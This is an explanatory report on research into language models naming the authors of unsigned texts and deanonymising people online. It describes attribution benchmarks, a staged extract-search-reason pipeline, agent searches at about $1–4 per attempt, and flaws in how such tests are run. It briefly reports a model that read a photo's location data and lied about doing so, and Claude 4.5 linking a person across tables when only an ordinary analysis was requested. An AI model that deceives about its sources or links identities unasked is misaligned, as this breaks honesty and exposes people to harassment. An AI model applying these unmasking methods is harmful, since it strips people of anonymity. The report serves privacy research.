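*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 18,677 texts. Each model received one text at a time through an API, with no web access or other tools, no list of candidate authors and no other writing samples. The prompt asked for a list of observations, an explanation, a name and a confidence between 0 and 1, and told the model to give its best answer even if it was unsure.

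Using an API mattered here too, because in an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text they had written.

To rule out recall, the researchers used texts that had never been public or had only just appeared. Most of the texts were peer reviews, 15,136 in all, written by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no training data could have linked the reviews to the people who wrote them.

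One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access to the reviews because he was a programme chair of ICML. The University of Maryland's institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the study. Daumé ran every ICML experiment himself and never showed the reviews to his co-authors. The model providers received the text of each review but no names, and he did the scoring locally. The paper gives only aggregate results for these reviews.

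Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own private reviews. The other texts were journal reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments that appeared online after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. These are the shares of texts for which each model gave the right name (Fable and Opus are Anthropic's Claude models):

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
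|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Six researchers' private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Papers on arXiv | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

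The scores leave out refusals, which occurred on under 2% of texts. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For ICML, a name matched even if the model shortened the first name or left out a middle name. Requiring an exact match would reduce Fable 5.2's score to 50.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, scored 8% or less on every set.

In the ICML task, knowing that the text is a review for a machine-learning conference narrows the possible authors to a few thousand people, but a random guess among the actual reviewers would still be right only about once in 3,300 tries. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so it could have scored at most 84%, which means it was right about nine times out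 of ten when the reviewer was listed.

The score on journal reviews is low because many of them appear to be AI-written. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, classified 770 of the 1,559 reviews as written by AI, and models could name the person behind only 1–4% of those. Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the rest. It named 78% of the reviewers for Nature Portfolio journals, who are often prominent experts, though there were only 90 such reviews. Excluding papers that Pangram classified as AI-written raises the score on papers from 46% to 57%.

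Fable 5.2 did better on longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Piper's 125 words may therefore not be a typical case. The Reddit comments were all at least 200 words long, which is much longer than most comments.

Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It named the right user in all five runs for 25% of the comments and in none for 63%, so the outcome depended mostly on the comment and its writer. Stevens's large day-to-day swings seem to be unusual, or to come from the chat app rather than the model.

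### Knowing when the name is right

Someone trying to unmask a writer could use Fable 5.2's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to trust. On the publicly available texts, the model gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. A person who acted only on those answers would have a recall of about 22%. The model's overall accuracy on these texts was 27%, so this rule keeps about four-fifths of its correct answers and discards nearly all of the wrong ones.

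Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17%. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. The 87% figure doesn't cover the ICML reviews. The same rule, accepting answers given with at least 25% confidence, works much less well for other models. Under it, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 53% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7%.

### Writers the model already knows

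The most likely reason a model recognises some writers and not others is how much of each person's writing it saw in training. Outsiders can't inspect the leading models' training data, so Desai and colleagues measured this exposure indirectly.

On Reddit, they counted each user's posts and comments in the same forum over a year:

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Right username, Fable 5.2 | Right username, Opus 5.5 |
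|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy also depended heavily on the forum. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may favour programming forums when they choose training data.

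For fiction, the researchers grouped authors by how many ratings their books had on Goodreads. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4% of the stories by authors without a profile there, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by authors with more than 10,000.

The model's self-rated familiarity with a writer was a simpler and better predictor of whether it would name them. Researchers gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories and 78% of published reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown. Any overall average therefore depends heavily on how many of the writers a model knows.

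On Reddit, Opus 5.5's rating had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen account the model identified scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen account it missed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17–56% of the familiar ones and at most 14% of the others, so the rating contains information that the number of posts does not.

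Fable 5.2's accuracy in identifying each ICML reviewer correlated only weakly with the reviewer's academic prominence (0.13 with number of papers published and 0.11 with number of citations). It correlated more strongly, at 0.31, with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. All three correlations are probably too low, because the average reviewer wrote fewer than five of the reviews, which makes individual accuracy a noisy measure.

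AI-written texts offer another way to check the effect of exposure in training data. Desai and colleagues had 34 AI models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which one had written each text. Opus 5.5 named the exact version for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025. It did so for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. The older models had had more time to appear in its training data.

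This evidence is correlational, and well-known authors may also have more distinctive styles or write longer texts. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of the pattern, which appears for Reddit users, novelists, reviewers and AI models. A clean test would train two copies of a model, one with a person's writing and one without, and compare their answers.

Opus 5.5 could also imitate the comments of particular Reddit users when given only a username and the name of the forum. It was then asked to identify the users from these imitations. It recognised at least one of two imitations for 45% of the 166 familiar accounts it had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 unfamiliar accounts it had not identified. The model evidently stores some kind of profile of the users it can identify, although an imitation may copy their favourite subjects as well as their style.

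### More reasoning for half-remembered writers

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, matters most for writers a model knows slightly. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy, with the accounts grouped by its own familiarity rating:

| Familiarity | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
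|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

A plausible explanation is that the model recognises very familiar writers at once but may have to consider several possibilities before it recalls those it remembers only weakly. Other researchers have found the same pattern when models recall obscure facts.

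The rise from 8% to 38% is based on only 19 accounts, so its exact size is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts, which makes the general pattern more credible. The finding of almost no change on very familiar accounts is less general, since Opus 5.5 rose from 76% to 88% on them.

Whether a test detects the ability can depend on the effort setting. Fable 5.2 seems unable to name unfamiliar accounts at high effort, but it names one in twelve at maximum effort.

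### Topic or style

A model might name an author without recognising anything about the writing. If only five people work on a problem, an unsigned paper about it probably comes from one of them. Desai and colleagues tested this possibility with 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 information about each paper's topic and asked for one junior and one senior researcher who work on it. In a separate run, they gave it the full text and asked for the most likely junior and senior authors.

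| Information given to Opus 5.5 | Named at least one author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

Keywords alone are not enough to identify the author, but the title and abstract account for much of the result. The remaining 23 points can't be attributed to style alone, because a full paper also contains the authors' methods, datasets and citations. In a sample of 34 papers, 23 points is also only about eight papers.

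Topic explains much less for peer reviews. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time with the review itself. So the text of the review must contain most of the usable evidence.

Some of that evidence is content rather than style. Reviewers often recommend their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews cited the reviewer's own work, so these citations can't explain most of the correct answers in that set. Desai and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ICML, so it's unclear how much self-citations contributed to the 55%.

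A reviewer in *Nature Sustainability* wrote, "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", and discussed how economic growth relates to wellbeing over the long run. Fable 5.2 correctly named Caspar Kaiser, with 27% confidence. It cited the self-description, the specialist argument about growth and wellbeing, the British spelling and the slightly non-native phrasing. The first two clues would narrow the candidates to a small group, and the language might then distinguish between them.

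However, the explanation may not describe how the model found the name. The chatbots Piper tested justified correct answers with nonsense, such as a claim that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had a model check factual claims in explanations of ICML answers against web searches, and it found support for 96% of the claims. But a true fact about a person isn't necessarily what led the model to that person's name.

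Rewriting the texts is a better test because it changes the style while trying to keep the content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less recognisable, then asked Opus 5.5 for the author again. Its average accuracy on the rewritten versions was:

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
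| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Wording therefore seems to matter a lot for the private reviews and very little for papers. Content or deeper writing habits are often enough to identify very familiar authors, even in fiction. Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 of the 34 stories by such writers before the stories were rewritten, and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

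The comparison isn't perfect. A rewrite can blur a technical argument as well as the style, and it can leave habits intact, such as the order in which someone makes points. A model may also decline more often to name a person if the rewritten text looks AI-written.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) reduced the influence of topic in another way, by choosing candidate authors from closely related fields. Language models picked the right author of a scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Broad differences in subject can't explain this result, but a model may still have more information than a human about each candidate's narrower interests.

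The AI-written texts provide the clearest evidence that models can recognise an author without help from the topic. All 34 AI models wrote from the same set of prompts, so the assigned subject could not reveal which model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 still named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Burrows' Delta also separated these three companies' models. But there are only a few such companies, and their models' writing is widespread on the internet, so this is much easier than recognising one person among thousands.

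The human data can't separate style from content this cleanly, because conferences assign reviewers to papers in their own field, Reddit users choose forums that interest them, and novelists return to favourite themes. A better experiment would have many people whose writing is in the models' training data write about the same assigned subjects, then compare the models' accuracy on those texts with their accuracy on texts about subjects the writers normally choose.

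## Finding a person by search and matching

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. Models can sometimes do this from memory, as Desai and colleagues showed by asking them who wrote a single text. To identify someone it doesn't remember, a model has to collect clues, search for people who match them and check the best candidates.

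### How few facts it takes

By 2000, many American states were sharing or selling hospital records that left out patients' names but often kept their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts with each voter's name and address. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters, so many of them would have had a unique combination.

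Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from census data that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was probably unique for 87% of Americans. The share was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code calculation with data from the next census and got 63%.

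A person's tastes can identify them too. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

Unusual choices help most in identifying a person. If only one subscriber in 1,000 has rated a certain film, knowing that someone rated it narrows 480,189 records to about 480. A second film that is just as rare, and unrelated to the first, leaves less than one other record on average. Narayanan and Shmatikov gave rare films more weight and accepted a match only if the best record scored well above the second best. They then tried to match the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found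 two very strong matches, but could not confirm them.

This method needs the same columns in both datasets, such as film, rating and date. Free text, such as forum comments, seemed safer because it has no columns. Someone had to read it, notice the useful details and search for a person who fitted, and few targets were worth that much work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that anonymity held up because identifying people, though possible, took so much work.

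Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on samples of 1,000 subscribers, giving models plain-language instructions instead of a matching formula designed by specialists. With eight ratings, the models and the original method all found at least 97% of the records. With only two, GPT-5 found 79%, the original method 56–60%, and Claude 4.5 53%, with large differences between samples.

### Measuring the work in stages

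*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. A model first reads a person's posts and extracts lasting, distinctive facts. An invented example in the paper describes a paediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps pythons and brews mead. Software then searches a large set of candidates for the most similar profiles. A model reasons about this shortlist and picks the best match. Calibration estimates how likely each match is to be right, so the user can accept only the most likely ones.

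When a system works in separate stages, a tester can see where it loses right answers. In one test, the search ranked the right account first for about 60% of people and in the top 15 for about 80%. The model saw only those 15 accounts, so it could not have found more than about 80% of the people, however well it reasoned.

A test like this needs people whose identities the tester already knows, but unmasking strangers to get them would cause the harm the test is meant to study. One solution is to anonymise the accounts of people who have already identified themselves. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their own LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues had a model remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from such accounts, then tested whether their system could match the accounts to the LinkedIn profiles. The other solution is to split one person's posts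 into two profiles and test whether the system can match them.

Both methods probably make the task too easy. People who link to their CV are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than someone's main and secret accounts. To make the halves less alike, Lermen and colleagues took them from different forums or left a year between them.

These are the results. The percentages are recall, the share of people the system found, when 99% or 90% of its answers were right:

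| Task | People to find | Candidates | Older method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Match a Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later posts | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

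The older method, an adaptation of the Netflix attack, did badly partly because it had less information. When matching users' earlier and later posts, it used only the names of the forums each user had posted in, while the models read the comments. The models' advantage was much smaller in the film test, which is a fairer comparison because both approaches used the same films, ratings and dates. The models also did better when people had shared more. At 90% precision, they found 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

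On the LinkedIn task, search alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. At 90% precision the gain was smaller, from 26.3% to 54.2%. Reasoning therefore seems to help the system find more matches and identify which ones are likely to be correct.

The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks. It corresponds to about 445 right answers and only four wrong ones, so one or two confident mistakes could change it a lot. In a separate comparison of candidate pools, also with 89,000 accounts, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% at the same precision, well outside the 42–48% confidence interval they give for the first figure.

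The task gets gradually harder as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, recall fell from 90% with 10 candidates to 68% with 1,000 and 55% with 89,000, or roughly 9 points for each tenfold increase. Extending that trend to 100 million candidates gives 27%, but this is a guess, since that pool is more than a thousand times larger than any tested.

Lermen and colleagues also gave the whole job to an agent, a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps. Given anonymised profiles of 338 Hacker News users, the agent correctly named 226 (67%). It gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Results were weaker on two small groups of Reddit users, where the agent correctly named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 people from a careers forum, with one wrong name.

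### Interviews with real participants

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI, about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. The participants included 125 scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss a published work and had a model with web search look for it. The model found the publication for six of them. The search took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 per interview.

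Nobody outside Anthropic had the participants' names, so Li checked the matches by hand. The model had given its highest confidence to seven, and Li rejected one because the project was probably still unpublished. Finding the publication doesn't always identify the speaker, since a paper, unlike a thesis, may have several authors. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

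Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, and judged that it had named nine correctly and two incorrectly. Ko and colleagues confirmed six. Nine is 27% of the 33 scientists tried but 7% of all 125, and the second figure is the better guide to the risk for a scientist who took part.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched for all 1,250 participants and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the model gave the same name in at least three of four runs. This removes unstable guesses but would not catch a mistake the model makes every time. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 matches, but they also accepted cases where the search led only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. After a standard tool masked names and other explicit identifiers in those 53 transcripts, models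 could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers.

### Interviews with known answers

None of the counts from the real interviews can be fully checked, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a test for which they know every answer. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions and linked to pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to invent an interview with each person about AI at work. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers, then asked models to name the speaker in each interview. In a separate check, people trying to tell the invented interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

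Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named between 47% and 48% of the speakers, and two of those five used models with downloadable weights. This is far above the 3.4% for the real interviews, but these speakers are easier to find. They all have public pages, and 43% are journalists, filmmakers or company heads. The model that wrote the interviews also had instructions to include as many of the facts as would fit naturally.

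Models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, averaged over the configurations. A professor's university, research field and publications are usually on the web and together fit only one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

Some of these answers came from memory. With search switched off, three models with downloadable weights still named 15–28% of the speakers. Even with search on, Kimi K3 often included the right name in its first query, before it had seen any web pages. Lermen and colleagues argued that memory alone could not explain their results, because more reasoning raised recall. That is weak evidence, since Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helps models remember writers they know only slightly. Switching off search, as Wen and Li did, tests the role of memory more directly.

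The search step limited the scores more than the reasoning did. When the speaker's name appeared anywhere in the search results, models identified the speaker correctly 91% of the time. But even for the best configuration, the name appeared in the results for only 53% of the interviews. All the models used the same search service, so a better one might have raised every score. Searching for longer didn't reliably help. The five best configurations had almost the same accuracy, although the slowest took six times as long as the fastest.

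Wen and Li also tested an instruction not to identify anyone. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97% to zero on a sample of 143 interviews, but the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of them. The model followed the instruction in its answers, so its zero accuracy is weak evidence that it couldn't have named the speakers.

### When most people have no match

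The precision measured in a test depends on how many of the people in it have a match to find. All 338 Hacker News users had a public identity that the agent could in principle discover, but many real accounts belong to people who have left no other trace online.

The agent gave a wrong name for 25 of the 338, or 7.4%. Suppose someone runs it on 1,000 accounts and only one in ten has a findable owner. If it finds 67% of those 100 people and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all 1,000 accounts, it gives 67 right names and 74 wrong ones. The same agent's precision would fall from 90% to about 48%.

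Even 48% may be too optimistic. The 7.4% comes from people who could be found, and in most of those cases the right answer was available to stop the agent from choosing a wrong one. Among the 112 people it failed to name, it gave a wrong name for 25, or 22%. If it did the same for accounts with no findable owner, precision would be about 24%. Lermen and colleagues give a general formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)U).

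Here π is the share of accounts with a match. T is the share of those accounts that get the right name, and M is the share that get a wrong one. U is the share of accounts without a match that get any name at all. With the agent's T of 67% and M of 7.4%, the precision is:

| Accounts with a match | If U is 7.4% | If U is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% | 24% |
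| 1 in 100 | 8% | 3% |

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use. They see no reason why a well-calibrated system would guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about the ones they tested. They conclude that a guess is likely to be right in any setting.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even with a constant rate of wrong guesses. If that rate stayed at 7.4% and recall fell to 20%, precision would drop to 73% even if every account still had a match. A constant rate is also doubtful. In the paper's own tests, the agent gave wrong names for 3% of the careers-forum users and 20% of the academics, though both groups were small.

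When matches are rare, the researchers accept only the most certain ones. They added 5,000 Reddit users with no match among the candidates and measured how often the system named someone for them anyway. They then calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

This figure depends on an error rate too small for the test to measure. Among 100,000 users, ten would have a match, and the system would correctly identify 0.9 people on average. For 90% precision, it could give only 0.1 wrong names, or about one per million users. A test with 5,000 unmatched users can produce this result only if it records no wrong names. But recording no errors in 5,000 users is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.06%, which would mean about 60 wrong names per 100,000 users and a precision of 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues note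 that the estimate varies a lot when matches are rare. If one user in ten had a match, the same strict threshold would still give a precision of at least about 85%, so the approach is much more convincing in that case.

The problem is older than language models. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested their method after deleting a person's record, and it usually reported no match, as it should. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) also count false matches separately in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, which tests whether a chatbot company could recognise known users who send messages through an anonymising service. With the system set to wrongly match 10% of the users it had no records of, it recognised 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but at most about 10% of users in a larger, more general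 collection. If the company had records of half the people in that larger group, at least half of the matches would be wrong.

The real Anthropic interviews show a similar effect. On AgentDoxx, where every speaker has a public page, the high-confidence answers of the six strongest configurations were right 89–97% of the time. When Wen and Li searched the 1,250 real transcripts, 72 gave a high-confidence result that led to a named person and were then checked with repeated runs. Of these, 42 (58%) passed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wen and Li's search used a weaker model and passing the check doesn't prove a match. But one would expect a drop when most transcripts have no findable answer.

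### Cheaper, more capable or both

Lermen and colleagues think that models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing the effort needed to identify people, and not necessarily by exceeding human ability. They think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. This is plausible for a single profile, since an investigator can also look up an employer, a city and a hobby. However, Lermen and colleagues report no results for investigators working on the same profiles, so their estimate that identifying someone could take a person hours is not a measurement.

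Other evidence suggests that models are sometimes also more capable. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, models picked the right author of a scientific text far more often than human researchers did. But those researchers were not professional investigators, and recognising an author from a short text is a different task from searching the web for a person. The distinction between cost and ability is less clear for large-scale matching, because a person could in principle compare a LinkedIn profile with 89,000 forum accounts, though in practice nobody would do it.

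If the main change is lower cost, a test that only checks whether a model can do something an expert can't will miss it. If an investigator needs three hours per account and charges $50 an hour, a stalker with $1,000 could have six accounts investigated, or use the agent to try between 250 and 1,000. A tester who correctly found that the agent merely equalled the investigator could still badly underestimate the number of people at risk.

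Testers can account for cost by reporting the price per correct name. For the Hacker News users, $1 to $4 per attempt comes to between $1.50 and $6 per correct name. If only one account in ten has a findable owner, the price rises to between $15 and $60, with at least one wrong name for every correct one on average. Anyone using the names would then have to pay to check them or risk harassing the wrong person, a harm that neither price nor recall measures.

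A model may link records even when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two ten-row tables, one anonymous and one with identifying records, that had exactly one person in common. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether people who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. The matching was easy because the tables were so small. But a test that always asks for a name would not measure how often a model offers one unprompted.

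## Errors that inflate a score or hide an ability

A model's score is too high if the model got the answer from something other than the clues in the test, and too low if the model could have worked out the answer but didn't give it. Many early reports came from people using ordinary chat accounts, where both errors are easy to make.

### Location data, memory and account settings

A phone usually stores a photo's GPS coordinates in the image file's EXIF data, and a model that can run code can read them. *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes a test with a photo of a stretch of road, a house and some hills, taken from a bar near Willison's home in El Granada, California. OpenAI's o3 cropped and enlarged parts of the photo for almost seven minutes, then guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away. Its second guess was "Half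 Moon Bay–El Granada".

Willison reasons that the model wouldn't have put Cambria first if it had read the coordinates. He got similar results with screenshots, which don't copy the original EXIF data. Using screenshots is a sensible precaution, because he also passes on a report that the model once read the data and lied about it. A model's list of visual clues can't rule out such a leak, since Talreja and colleagues found that models often explain even correct locations badly.

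Willison had to turn off ChatGPT's memory before the test to stop the model from using his earlier conversations. He later discovered that o3 also had access to his approximate location, Half Moon Bay. This undermines the most impressive part of the result, since the second guess was a place the system already associated with him. Google's Gemini app openly used his location. When he sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API instead, the model confidently chose a restaurant patio in the wrong town.

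His best control was to use photos taken thousands of miles from home, in rural Madagascar and in Buenos Aires. Information about where he lived could only have misled the model there, and its answers were still convincing. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* used a prompt with instructions not to read file data and to flag any hint from the user's address. This control is weaker than removing the information because the tester has to rely on the model to report its own leak.

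*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the Champion Division. Patterson was closer in three rounds, but o3 won on points because its two best guesses were so accurate. Patterson also planted false coordinates in image files and reminded o3 that it could use code to read them. In one file, the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, but the picture showed a coffee-growing region of the Andes. The model noticed the mismatch and disregarded the coordinates.

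The false coordinates replaced the true ones in the file, so o3's accurate guesses must have come from something else. The test doesn't show that o3 would ignore correct coordinates, because coordinates in Bangkok are easy to reject when the picture shows the Andes. Coordinates 20 km from the real place would be a harder test of whether o3 relies on the file.

For unsigned texts, the equivalent leak is the user's own name. Stevens cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat before asking Claude Opus 4.7 who he was. When he tried the prompt without the two paragraphs he had written, the model couldn't name him, so the account and the wording of the question were not enough to identify him. Desai and colleagues worked mostly through APIs and stripped bylines, email addresses and author biographies from the texts. They also left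 out Reddit comments that contained any form of the commenter's username.

### Test items the model has already seen

Old photo collections are a problem because models may have trained on them. Li and colleagues built three new photo sets partly for this reason, and *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that public online images can inflate scores.

*GEO-Detective* (2025) instead compares an agent with a plain model that uses the same underlying model, and argues that any contamination would affect the two equally. That is doubtful, because extra reasoning helps models recall writers they have only partly memorised, and it may do the same for photos, which would favour the agent. Even if the effects were equal, both scores could be too high. The paper's second check is stronger because it uses a newer dataset that is unlikely to be in the training data, though it covers only six American cities.

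A test can also leak when none of its photos appear in the reference data, the images that a system trains on or searches. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether geolocation systems recognise the photographer rather than the place. Photos from one account often share a camera, shooting habits and a region. In four of the five benchmarks they audited, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers who also had images in the reference data.

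Jiang and colleagues then rebuilt the reference data for the street-view collection OSV-5M so that it shared no photographers with the test images. This made the reference data smaller, so they created a control of the same size by removing images at random. Random removal changed how accurately three specialised systems named the country by at most 1.2 percentage points. Separating the photographers lowered accuracy by 27 to 39 points compared with that control. PLONK, one of the three systems, fell from 73.2% to 46.6%.

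The leak had also made general models look weaker than they were compared with specialised ones. Without it, PLONK dropped from first place to fourth, while the general models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol rose to first and second. The same leak probably also raised the score of the trained baseline that names the right country for 68% of OSV-5M's test images. Jiang and colleagues treat the general models as unaffected because these models don't use the reference data. However, the models' developers don't publish their training data, which could include photos from the same accounts.

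The fifth benchmark, Im2GPS3k, has no shared photographers, but only 198 people took its 2,997 test images, and ten of them took a third of the images. A model that happens to be good at recognising those ten people's favourite places would score well, so the set provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

When a company keeps its training data private, testers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) does this in three ways for questions about places. The first check changes the order of the answer options, since a model that has memorised an item may do better with the original order. The second is a quiz designed to detect memorised items, and the third rewords the prompt. The paper found little sign of memorisation, except that GPT-6 Luna did slightly better with the original order. These checks can miss a model that has learned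 the facts in an item but not its wording.

New material is more reliable, but Desai and colleagues note that a stated training cutoff generally covers only the first phase of training, so only texts published after a model's release are completely safe. All of their public texts meet this standard for Opus 5.5, but 8% appeared before the release of GPT-6.1 Sol and 23% before that of Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, was released about ten days after the researchers finished collecting texts, so its results on the public texts depend on its stated cutoff of June 2026. The private peer reviews avoid this problem, and Fable 5.2 did even better on them.

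### Finding the answer online

If a photo or text is already online, a model with search may find the original page instead of deducing the answer. Testers can switch search off or use unpublished material, which is why Bellingcat stops using photos in its tests after publishing them.

Web search can inflate a score when a model looks up a clue. In Patterson's Austrian round, o3 searched for a web address it had read on a taxi and found the town's name on the website. In Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson concedes that the search probably mattered in that round. He later replayed without search the two rounds in which o3 had used it, and reported nearly identical guesses.

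GeoGuessr's rules forbid such searches, so the original match was unfair as a contest. But a model with search is the realistic test of what a stalker could do. Testers who report scores both with and without search let readers see how much the result depends on it.

### Counting only the hits

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to identify them from an unsigned text, and it succeeds for 20. Half of those 20 post the result, but only one in 50 of the other 980 people does. Readers then see about 10 successes and 20 failures, and may conclude that the model succeeds a third of the time, although the true rate is 2%.

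The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023, updated into 2026) is a bibliography on "truesight", a nickname for a model's ability to recognise people from their writing. Several entries have titles that report a success, such as "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch". The directory is useful for finding cases, but nobody could calculate a success rate from it because it doesn't record how many people tried and failed.

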